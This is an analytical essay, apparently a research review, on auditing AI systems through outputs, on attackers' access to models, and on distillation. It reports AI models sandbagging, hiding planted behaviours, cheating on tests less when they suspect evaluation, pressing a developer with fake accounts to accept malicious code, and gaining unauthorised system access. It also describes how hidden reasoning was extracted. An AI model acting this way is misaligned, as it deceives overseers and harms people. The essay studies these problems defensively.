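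In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagging model to full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team's final result was two out of five.

An auditor can fine-tune a model without seeing inside it. The auditor changes the model and then looks at its outputs again, so the gain came from being allowed to do more rather than from richer feedback. The gain may not carry over to every kind of sandbagging, since models with a planted password may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues studied one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, so they don't offer general detection rates.

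### Where output-only tools did better

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, that could start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The investigator worked on each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

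The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. One gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another had the model write the user's next message, and the third wrote the beginning of the model's reply for it. A helper model supplied a wide range of prompts for each tool. Without the helper, the tools did no better than chat.

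None of the five tools that used internals did as well. They raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confessing. The worst tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead.

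One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Chat rarely exposed it, and the internal tools never helped. But when the model had to write the user's part, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Internal tools could help with other behaviours. A sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the output-only tools raised it to 15.

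Auditors may still have reason to ask for the weights, because the comparison is partly between tools at different stages of development. The internal tools produced long, noisy results that a small model had to interpret. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, a strong clue about a model trained to cheat on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed up the clue. The output-only tools also had a helper and used actions that many chat products don't allow, so an auditor with an ordinary customer account could not have used them all.

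The scoring was generous too, because nine wrong guesses didn't lower the score. AISI's blue team had failed mostly by accusing honest models, and AuditBench doesn't penalise that mistake. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Models that suspect a test

An audit is informative about ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several of the properties that make AI oversight possible are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

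A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the figure alone doesn't show that the test results were wrong. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

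A small experiment on Anthropic's models found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line cut cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may also fit OpenAI's findings better than it first appears, because the added line identified the task as a test and also hinted at what the test was about.

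Auditors who read only outputs may not learn that a model suspects it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools found signs of suspicion in about 29% of test transcripts from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, even though the model had written nothing about it. Using internal readouts, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. The objection seems fair, since a reader needs to know both the size and the direction of the effect to correct the results.

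Even with inside access, experts can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and AISI over whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

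A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation casts doubt on its good behaviour but doesn't similarly excuse its bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

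More realistic tests might reduce the problem. AISI has built a tool that imitates real deployment, but it found that every model tested, including Mythos Preview, could reliably tell the tool's scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to do so.

### When the auditor gets a different system

A provider can also cause test results to differ from how a system behaves in use. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor and the customers are using the same system. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public chatbot ranking. This version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta released. Meta had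 labelled the entry experimental, but many people who saw the ranking took it as a score for the released model.

The refund gate could do the same by keeping a list of the auditor's accounts and switching off its postcode rule for them. The answers would look fair however many claims the auditor submitted from those accounts. Inside access might not help either, because a dishonest shop could show the auditor a copy of the rules with the postcode rule removed.

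The remedy is to query the gate as an ordinary customer would. Cen and Alur mention "sock puppet" audits, in which auditors use programs to impersonate a platform's users, and note that third-party auditors sometimes don't tell the company they are testing it. An auditor can submit the same claims through the official connection and through ordinary accounts, then compare the answers. Black-box access has an advantage here because it is the only kind an auditor can get without the provider's help. Auditors don't have this advantage before release, when the provider controls every connection to the system.

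### What outside evaluators receive now

In 2024, Casper and colleagues found that publicly known voluntary outside audits relied on queries and a little documentation. Queries are still the usual method, although companies now involve outsiders more often.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the strongest written provisions for outside testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched for evaluators and found none. Under the code, evaluators should get adequate access, information and time, but companies have considerable room to decide what is adequate.

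In Britain, access depends on the companies' cooperation. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released the previous version without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A month later, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

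Companies now regularly cover outside testing in their own reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes a capability assessment by METR, an independent evaluator. However, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time for testing before each release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

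Some evaluators also receive records of what models have done in the past. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set their own search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to someone else's real computer system. An auditor who could only query the model could not have found it.

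## What did simulations built on this restriction find?

Axionic Agency VII, a January 2026 series of papers by McFadzean, tests whether adversaries can permanently bring down a simulated government. The adversaries cannot see inside the government, and the signals they receive mean nothing to them. None brought it down permanently, although the most damaging one left nobody in charge about 90% of the time.

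This is one small project. McFadzean wrote the papers with ChatGPT 5.2, and the six that report experiments are dated 5 to 9 January. All the figures below come from study notes on the papers, published as *Axionic Papers* (2026), not from the papers themselves. According to *Axionic Agency Research*, an AI studying the framework wrote the notes. They may contain mistakes, and some of their numbers conflict. Searches for the project by name found no independent replication or criticism.

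### A government that runs on leases

Whoever governs the simulated system holds authority on a lease, which expires unless the system renews it. *Authority After Reflection* (2026) explains that authority is leased because the kernel, the central program that grants it, may have to choose among successors too complex for it to analyze. So the kernel gives a successor power for a limited time, on stated conditions, and checks only whether the successor keeps to them.

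*Epistemic Noise Tolerance in Constitutional Governance* (McFadzean, 2026) describes the rest of the mechanism. Simulated time is divided into epochs, and at the end of each one the kernel checks a fixed list of commitments and records a pass or a fail. Too many fails in a row make a candidate ineligible for the next lease. If no candidate is eligible, authority lapses and nobody governs. During a lapse, the timed amnesty lowers the failure counts on a fixed timetable, regardless of what anyone does, until someone is eligible again.

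The refund gate could work the same way. Suppose the shop lets several outside programs compete to run the gate, a week at a time. Every night, a supervisor checks whether the program in charge answered all its claims and kept a proper log. After four bad nights in a row, a program can't have another week. If no program qualifies, the gate shuts. The shop then removes one bad night from each program's record every five days, and the gate reopens when a program qualifies.

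The main result of each run is authority availability, the share of time that somebody holds authority. Even with no adversary, it was only 66.57% in the last two experiments and about 63.8% in an earlier one.

High availability can be a bad sign, because availability doesn't measure what the holder does with its power. When one of McFadzean's hostile programs did the minimum needed to stay eligible, availability rose to 99.98%. In the noise experiments, random errors corrupted the results of the kernel's checks, yet at a noise level of 50% a program still held authority 80.9% of the time. If that level means each result had an even chance of being flipped, the checks no longer carried any information about the program in charge. *Epistemic Interference Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Recovery* (McFadzean, 2026) calls this kind of government a "Zombie Executive" and defends it as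 better than one that nobody can remove.

### What the adversaries could see

The observation interface contains four signals. The adversary learns whether authority lapsed and whether a renewal succeeded, failed or never took place. It also learns the phase of the amnesty (inactive, early, middle or late) and an eligibility category, such as "ineligible" or one failure away from it.

The amnesty phase and the eligibility category summarize the kernel's own records. A customer would know that the gate was closed, but not that the program running it had been one bad night away from disqualification. The program itself might have that information, and McFadzean's adversaries seem to act as the governing program, so the interface is defensible, though it reveals a lot to an adversary that supposedly cannot see inside the system.

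The signals also carry some meaning. Each of McFadzean's reactive adversaries is a fixed table that lists an action for every signal. In one table, the adversary changes its behaviour when it is one failure away from losing eligibility. An adversary that didn't know what the code for that category meant would have no reason to pick that moment. McFadzean interpreted the signals beforehand and wrote the result into the table, so that interpretation is prior knowledge, part of m₀ in the earlier notation.

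Both features help the adversary, so neither makes the lack of collapses less impressive. But they make it harder to claim that the experiments measured what an adversary can do without semantic access.

### Up the ladder

The series begins with interference that follows no strategy. Over 260 runs, the test harness flipped some results of the kernel's checks. Flipping the result for one commitment changed nothing, because the kernel requires all three commitments to hold and the other two rarely both did. Flipping results constantly, at a rate of 20%, raised availability to 73.9%, well above the baseline. McFadzean attributes this to constant interference synchronizing with the recovery cycle and repeatedly resetting it. A simpler explanation is that most true results were fails, so a random flip usually turned a fail into a pass.

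McFadzean then did 130 runs with fixed adversaries, which ignore all signals. One broke the same commitment in every epoch, and availability fell only from 63.8% to 59.8%. Others kept their commitments on a schedule. Those that kept them at least once every four epochs held authority more than 99% of the time. When they kept them only once every five epochs or less often, availability dropped to 81–82%, probably because they then failed enough times in a row to lose eligibility.

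The four reactive adversaries had almost no effect. McFadzean ran each with ten seeds, the starting numbers for a simulation's random choices, and for nine of the ten the record of who held authority was identical to the baseline. The adversary that waited for the edge of eligibility was already ineligible most of the time, so it could seldom act. The adversaries also received signals only after authority had changed hands.

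The larger effects came from the adversaries with memory, and from those that learn:

| Adversary | Behaviour | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.57% |
| 50-epoch schedule | Submits an invalid commitment every 50 epochs | 40.26% |
| 100-epoch schedule | Does the same every 100 epochs | 17.57% |
| Phase locker | Does the same whenever the amnesty changes phase | 20.94% |
| Edge oscillator | Changes behaviour one failure away from ineligibility | 99.9988% |
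| Timing learner | Chooses among 16 timing patterns | 17.70% |
| Sustainment learner | Chooses among minimum effort, an invalid commitment and doing nothing | 40.15% |
| Strategy mixer | Mixes five ready-made strategies, with adjustable weights | 10.19% |

The 100-epoch schedule attacked half as often as the 50-epoch one but did far more damage. McFadzean attributes this to timing, since the rarer attacks coincided with the system's recovery. The phase locker attacked more than once per epoch on average but did slightly less damage than the 100-epoch schedule. The edge oscillator was harmless because the situation it waited for came up about once in 60,000 epochs.

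No run ended in permanent collapse, and no lapse in the runs with stateful or learning adversaries lasted longer than ten epochs. For the strategy mixer, where somebody governs 10.19% of the time, this limit means the average spell of authority can't be much longer than one epoch. If each epoch were one night at the refund gate, customers would find it open for about a day and then shut for up to ten. McFadzean calls this "bounded denial-of-service".

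### How many runs were there?

*Architectural Survivability Under Adversarial Pressure* (McFadzean, 2026), the last paper in the series, gives a total of about 90 runs for the five experiments from interference to learning. The runs in the individual papers add up to 580, with 260 for interference, 130 for fixed adversaries, 50 for the reactive experiment, 50 for memory (five configurations with ten seeds each) and 90 for learning. The figure of 90 was probably copied by mistake from the learning paper.

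Even the figure of 90 runs is doubtful, which matters because McFadzean uses it to calculate an upper limit on the probability of collapse. The results for the learning experiment list eight configurations of ten runs each, 80 in all. Five of the eight, including the baseline, match the results of the memory experiment to the last digit. They are probably the same runs, or exact repeats with the same seeds, so only 30 runs involved an adversary that learns.

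### Did memory or learning do the damage?

McFadzean's step-by-step comparison fails to isolate the effect of memory. The 100-epoch schedule counts as stateful because it keeps a counter, but the fixed adversaries could already use the current epoch number, so one of them could have followed the same schedule without memory. The schedule's timing did the damage, and a fixed adversary with that timing would presumably have done as much.

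The 100-epoch schedule did not need feedback either. It ignored every signal and was still the second most damaging adversary in the series. It did need a good period, which McFadzean supplied by choosing periods of 50 and 100 to test for resonance with the recovery cycle.

The evidence that learning helps is just as weak. The timing learner, whose scores for the different patterns had converged, finished within 0.13 percentage points of the 100-epoch schedule. The sustainment learner came equally close to the 50-epoch schedule, and the boundary it was meant to exploit never occurred in any run.

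That leaves the strategy mixer, the strongest adversary of all. The notes give the entropy of its strategies as 2.322 bits. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely, and for five options that maximum is

log₂5 ≈ 2.322 bits

So the mixer used its five strategies about equally often, as it would have if it had picked them at random. Its internal record passed through 3,001 states during the runs, but there is no sign that the mixer shifted toward the strategies that worked. It may have learned when to use each one, which this figure wouldn't show. A comparison with a mixer whose weights were fixed at equal values would have shown whether learning helped, but the reported configurations don't include one, so the drop to 10.19% could be entirely due to mixing the strategies.

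### Recovery by construction

The bigger problem is that the amnesty may make permanent collapse impossible whatever the adversary does. Suppose a candidate loses eligibility after k failures in a row, and the amnesty removes one failure every r epochs. A candidate with f failures at the start of a lapse is eligible again after

r × (f − k + 1) epochs

For example, with a limit of four failures, a candidate that has five when the lapse begins needs two removals to get down to three. If r is five, that takes ten epochs. The kernel makes no checks during a lapse, so f can't grow, and the adversary can't influence r or k. The wait is therefore the same whether or not an attacker has read the kernel's code.

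The results fit something like this formula, though the papers may not use it exactly. In the noise experiments, between 66% and 73% of lapses ended within one epoch of a multiple of the recovery interval. McFadzean also reports that recovery depends only on time.

If recovery works this way, the absence of collapses shows mainly that the code does what its designer intended. McFadzean could reply that guaranteed recovery is the purpose of the design, and the closing paper describes survival as something an architecture can enforce. That is a reasonable goal, but a short proof would be better evidence for it than 580 simulations. The proof would also hold for adversaries with any amount of semantic access, as long as they couldn't alter the kernel. The simulations are more useful for showing how little availability can remain even when recovery is guaranteed.

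The guarantee may have a gap. For instance, an eligible candidate might fail to take up its lease, and the rules for fixed adversaries exclude any that halt. McFadzean also leaves open whether several adversaries could prevent recovery by taking turns in control. All the adversaries in the series worked alone. A complete guarantee would also rule out collapse caused by a group, so either the question has an easy answer or the renewal rules are more complicated than they appear in the notes.

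### A boundary drawn by definition

*Architectural Survivability Under Adversarial Pressure* concludes from these results that an adversary needs abilities such as interpreting meaning, coordinating with or persuading others, influencing the kernel, or modeling itself as an agent to defeat the system. It defines all of these as beyond the "Architectural Sovereignty Boundary" and treats stronger attacks within the series' framework as a category error.

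No adversary in the series had any of these abilities, so the experiments can't show that the abilities would cause a collapse, and they don't show that an adversary needs them to cause one. McFadzean lists several kinds of learner that remain untested, including ones with recurrent memory, ones that use a long history of signals and ones whose memory grows without limit. None of them needs to understand a signal or influence the kernel. If one of them caused a collapse, the boundary would be in the wrong place, so it would be sensible to test them before treating the question as closed. On the simple account of the amnesty, only influence over the kernel would help, because an adversary that understood every signal would still have to wait for the clock.

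McFadzean claims less than the language about boundaries suggests. The closing paper does not claim that the system is aligned, that it is useful under attack, or that deception and coordination are harmless. The paper on memory accepts that availability of about 17% would be unacceptable in most deployments. The design also requires a setting that can tolerate periods when nobody is in charge. A shop can survive closing its refund gate for ten days, but in a safety-critical process that runs in real time, the lapse would itself be the failure. Within these limits, the papers make a plausible argument that a system can protect itself from permanent loss of authority by letting authority expire and return on a schedule, though it may be out of action most of the time as a result.

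### A follow-up that threw out its own results

*Sovereignty Under Adversarial Pressure* (McFadzean, 2026), from the next series, appeared a week after the learning experiment. It tests whether pressure can change what an agent chooses to do, using a different kind of system. In this system, described in *Constructing Reflective Sovereign Agency* (McFadzean, 2026), the agent must write a formal justification for each action, which a program then turns into a constraint on what the agent may do. If that step fails, the agent stops.

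McFadzean put the agent under four kinds of pressure: rewards, commands from a supposed authority, bureaucratic delays, and an adversary that adapted to the agent's behaviour. None redirected the agent's choices, but the agent often stopped acting altogether. *Failure Modes of Pressure* (2026), a summary of McFadzean's post about the results, reports that throughput fell by more than 50%.

Only the test with rewards clearly separated this agent from a control agent without the same protections. The control drifted towards the rewards and the protected agent didn't, but the design had barred the protected agent from citing rewards in its justifications. In the test with commands, neither agent obeyed in any step where it managed to act, so the test couldn't show whether the protections helped. In the test with bureaucratic delays, the original measure counted steps where the delays had blocked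 the agent as choices it had made. After McFadzean corrected this, neither agent showed the predicted drift.

The test with the adaptive adversary had the strictest checks. It counted only steps in which the agent had a real choice, and it compared each run with one in which a neutralised adversary applied the same amount of pressure. The main measure was mutual information, here meaning how much the adversary's moves help predict the agent's choices. An early attempt, Run 0b, failed the checks. It contained too few real choices, and the test software had sometimes substituted a fallback action for the agent's own. The adversary's behaviour also didn't vary, so the mutual information would have been zero even if the adversary had controlled the agent completely. McFadzean discarded the run and fixed the set-up. Run 0c produced 280 usable choices, about 57.5% of the steps, and showed no sign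 that the adversary had steered the agent.

The same checks would have helped the first series. In its reactive experiment, 36 of the 40 runs with an adversary had the same authority record as the baseline. Without them, an adversary that did nothing would have counted as another attack the system survived.

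## Is it realistic to assume that attackers cannot see inside?

McFadzean's adversaries could not see the kernel because the simulation never showed it to them. But real attackers may read a leaked document, take apart a copy of the product, or use a system's replies to work out what its owner meant to hide. Cryptographers have faced this problem since the nineteenth century, and most now design systems as if the attacker already knew how they work.

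### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers in an article called *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, which made him famous, was that a cipher system should "not demand secrecy" and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The third was that correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

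The telegraph had greatly increased the number of secret messages armies sent, and with it the number of people who had to encrypt them. All of these people had to know how the cipher worked, and the enemy might capture any of them. If the design leaked, an army had to invent a new cipher and retrain everybody, but if only the key leaked, it could pick another the same afternoon. Security therefore had to depend on keeping the key secret, because the key was easier to replace. Kerckhoffs asked armies to choose designs that would still work if the enemy had read them, though he did not ask them to publish those designs.

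The refund gate's cut-off is like a key, since the shop can change it overnight. But if the gate is secure only because nobody outside knows that it never checks claims from business accounts, a single former employee could reveal that gap, and the shop would have to redesign the gate.

The principle is about what an attacker knows beforehand, so a tester can follow it and still use observable-only feedback. Trained models fit the principle less well because they have no short key. A model's weights hold both its abilities and its weaknesses, and a company that loses them must train again to replace them.

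### An error message that decrypted secrets

In 1998, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker may need to see very little. A browser opening a secure connection to a website would choose a secret number, pack it into a standard format that began with two fixed bytes, encrypt the result with the site's public RSA key and send it. The server decrypted the message and checked the format, and some servers sent back a distinctive error if it was wrong. The error seemed harmless because it didn't show what the message contained.

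An attacker who had recorded someone else's encrypted message could send the server altered copies and note which ones caused the error. RSA lets anyone multiply the hidden number by a chosen factor without knowing the number. When an altered copy passed the format check, the attacker knew that the multiplied number started with the two fixed bytes, which ruled out most values of the original. Nearly all the copies failed and revealed almost nothing, like refusals at the code gate, but each success narrowed the remaining range, as every answer does at the cut-off gate. Bleichenbacher estimated that about a million messages were enough to recover the secret.

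The attacker could learn so much from the error because he already knew the format from a published standard. He did not need the key or a flaw in RSA itself.

The usual fix was to make servers respond the same way whatever had gone wrong, but this proved hard to do completely. In 2017, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found variants of the weakness at major websites, including Facebook and PayPal. Some servers no longer sent a distinctive error but still revealed the same information by how they closed the connection or by not replying at all.

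### How the inside gets out

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by sending it questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and companies also use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly warned about such campaigns, naming six Chinese companies and dating the activity back to at least late 2024.

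A copy made this way doesn't contain the original's weights, but its owner can inspect it freely and practice attacks on it. The companies in these cases apparently wanted the model's abilities, so the campaigns show that copying on this scale is feasible but not that anyone has used a copy to find weaknesses. Attackers can sometimes also recover part of the original by querying it. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

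Response times can reveal internal details too. Many providers store the results of processing a prompt to respond faster if the same text arrives again. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, by Chenchen Gu and colleagues (2025), measured these time differences and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared the stored results among customers, so a fast reply could show that somebody else had recently sent the same text. The timing also indicated something OpenAI had not made public, that one of its embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, read text strictly from left to right, as chatbots do.

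Attackers can also prepare on a public model that resembles the target. Gmail's malware scanner uses a small model called Magika, which Google has released publicly, to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that an attacker with the public copy could mislead Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, and so could send malware through Gmail. Google now uses a strengthened version, and a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time.

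Attacks prepared on a public model work less well if that model is only roughly similar to the target. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full access. But a closely similar model is often easy to find, because many companies start from somebody else's model and train it a little further.

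Other attackers get the information without querying the model. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A company may also give attackers its system by selling it. Raff and colleagues describe how people took apart Cylance, an anti-virus program, and used its list of trusted files to make malicious files look harmless. They could take it apart because it ran on customers' own computers.

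### What attackers do in practice

The case for the assumption rests mostly on the observed behavior of attackers. At a 2022 seminar on machine-learning security, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". To check this, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

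A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake login pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

Larger and later studies partly agree. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* analysed 451,000 real phishing sites and found that some avoided detection in fairly simple ways, such as leaving out the logo the detector looks for. Others imitated harmless logos or attacked the detection model's processing steps. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that intrusion detectors aren't built for outsiders to query, and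 that an intruder can change network traffic without knowing anything about the model.

Attackers may also see less of real systems than researchers assume. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected the outcome.

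Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, was to let outsiders query the model and see its outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1% allowed the access that a white-box attack on a finished model needs. The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with what 11 published black-box attacks required:

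| Queries open to outsiders | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |

(The remaining 19.1% did not answer.) Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, though, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and those make up 24.1% of the sample. The percentages also cover only public access, so they leave out what employees and clients can do. In addition, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned third-party models, which gives attackers a chance to practise on the original models.

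The evidence from phishing has a gap too, because the company supplied only pages that its detector was unsure about. A fully successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues are careful to leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The claim in their title also doesn't show whether attackers can see inside the system. An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still have seen inside it, and an attacker who has seen nothing may be computing gradients on a substitute model. The studies show which methods attackers chose when easy ones worked. If a company blocks those, attackers who still want to get in will have to try something else.

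Model theft suggests that such evidence can go out of date quickly. In 2025, Raff and colleagues thought it unrealistic that anyone would steal a model through queries, since building one's own would be easier and a copy would always lag behind. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges aimed at copying its models this way, so somebody evidently wanted a copy enough to make a large effort, even if it would lag slightly behind.

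### Do capable AI attackers change the evidence?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers take whichever route to their goal uses the fewest resources, and that researchers who count only queries overlook the largest resource, people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their own expertise.

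AI makes that expertise easier to get. In 2024, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues wrote in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* that inventing new ways around a defence was "strictly human so far". By 2026, Rahman and Kim's attacking model was writing its own false notes to get past a filter, and several of the notes worked before the model had received any feedback.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also dispute the slogan itself, predicting that real attackers "will compute gradients after all". They mean a different gradient, which measures how small changes in the attacker's own strategy would affect its success rate. An attacker can estimate it with reinforcement learning by observing only whether each attempt worked. Such an attacker uses the kind of mathematics that Apruzzese and colleagues failed to find in practice, but needs no access to the target's weights.

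Easier access to expertise doesn't necessarily lead to more sophisticated attacks, because AI also makes simple tricks easier. A phishing gang with a language model may just produce more pages without logos. The studies from 2022 and 2023 are least reliable for valuable targets, where the main obstacle used to be the skilled labour that a long attack required. There's still little direct evidence either way. As late as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* relied on the older finding that nobody had seen a real intruder use gradients.

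In the short term, AI attackers probably matter more for what they can learn from ordinary replies than for any new access to a system's internals.

### Hiding signals as a defence

Some companies deliberately limit what outsiders can observe. After Carlini's team recovered the final layers of Ada and Babbage, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack relied on probabilities that the interface returned, although the team also described slower versions that didn't need them. Similarly, in early experiments on image classifiers, hiding the scores made attacks take far more effort but didn't stop them. Hiding this information also makes a system less useful to customers. For example, a business can't send uncertain cases to a human reviewer if it doesn't know which cases are uncertain.

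#### Hidden reasoning

AI companies now put much more effort into hiding their models' reasoning, because it is so useful for training copies. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 from October 2026, Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second scored 71.8%.

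Attackers limited to a model's outputs have made its hidden reasoning appear in them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in July 2026, in which the operators manipulated conversations so that the model repeated its protected reasoning. They did this through the normal interface, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

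Both companies report large improvements since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data taken by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in which attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

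Neither figure shows how well the defences will last. Anthropic can count only the distillers it has noticed, and attackers who now fail will look for methods that OpenAI's test didn't include. Hiding the reasoning also leaves the answers visible, and a copy can learn a lot from them. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a larger model's actions without its reasoning. Its success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve using apps, rose from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the reasoning raised it to 35%. They then used a closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the teacher, training only on its visible outputs and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides. The small model reached 48% on AppWorld and went from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified.

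Measures against attackers also burden honest users. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. The Chinese report lists other drawbacks at Anthropic. Some developers have to update their software, and the filter that blocks extraction attempts also blocks some legitimate requests, fewer than one in a thousand. Customers pay for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

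#### Query limits

A limit on queries works only if the company can tell who is asking. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Any limit low enough to stop such a campaign would therefore stop many ordinary customers. NSA, CISA and FBI describe other ways around limits, including resellers that hide users' identities and software that switches routes when a provider blocks one.

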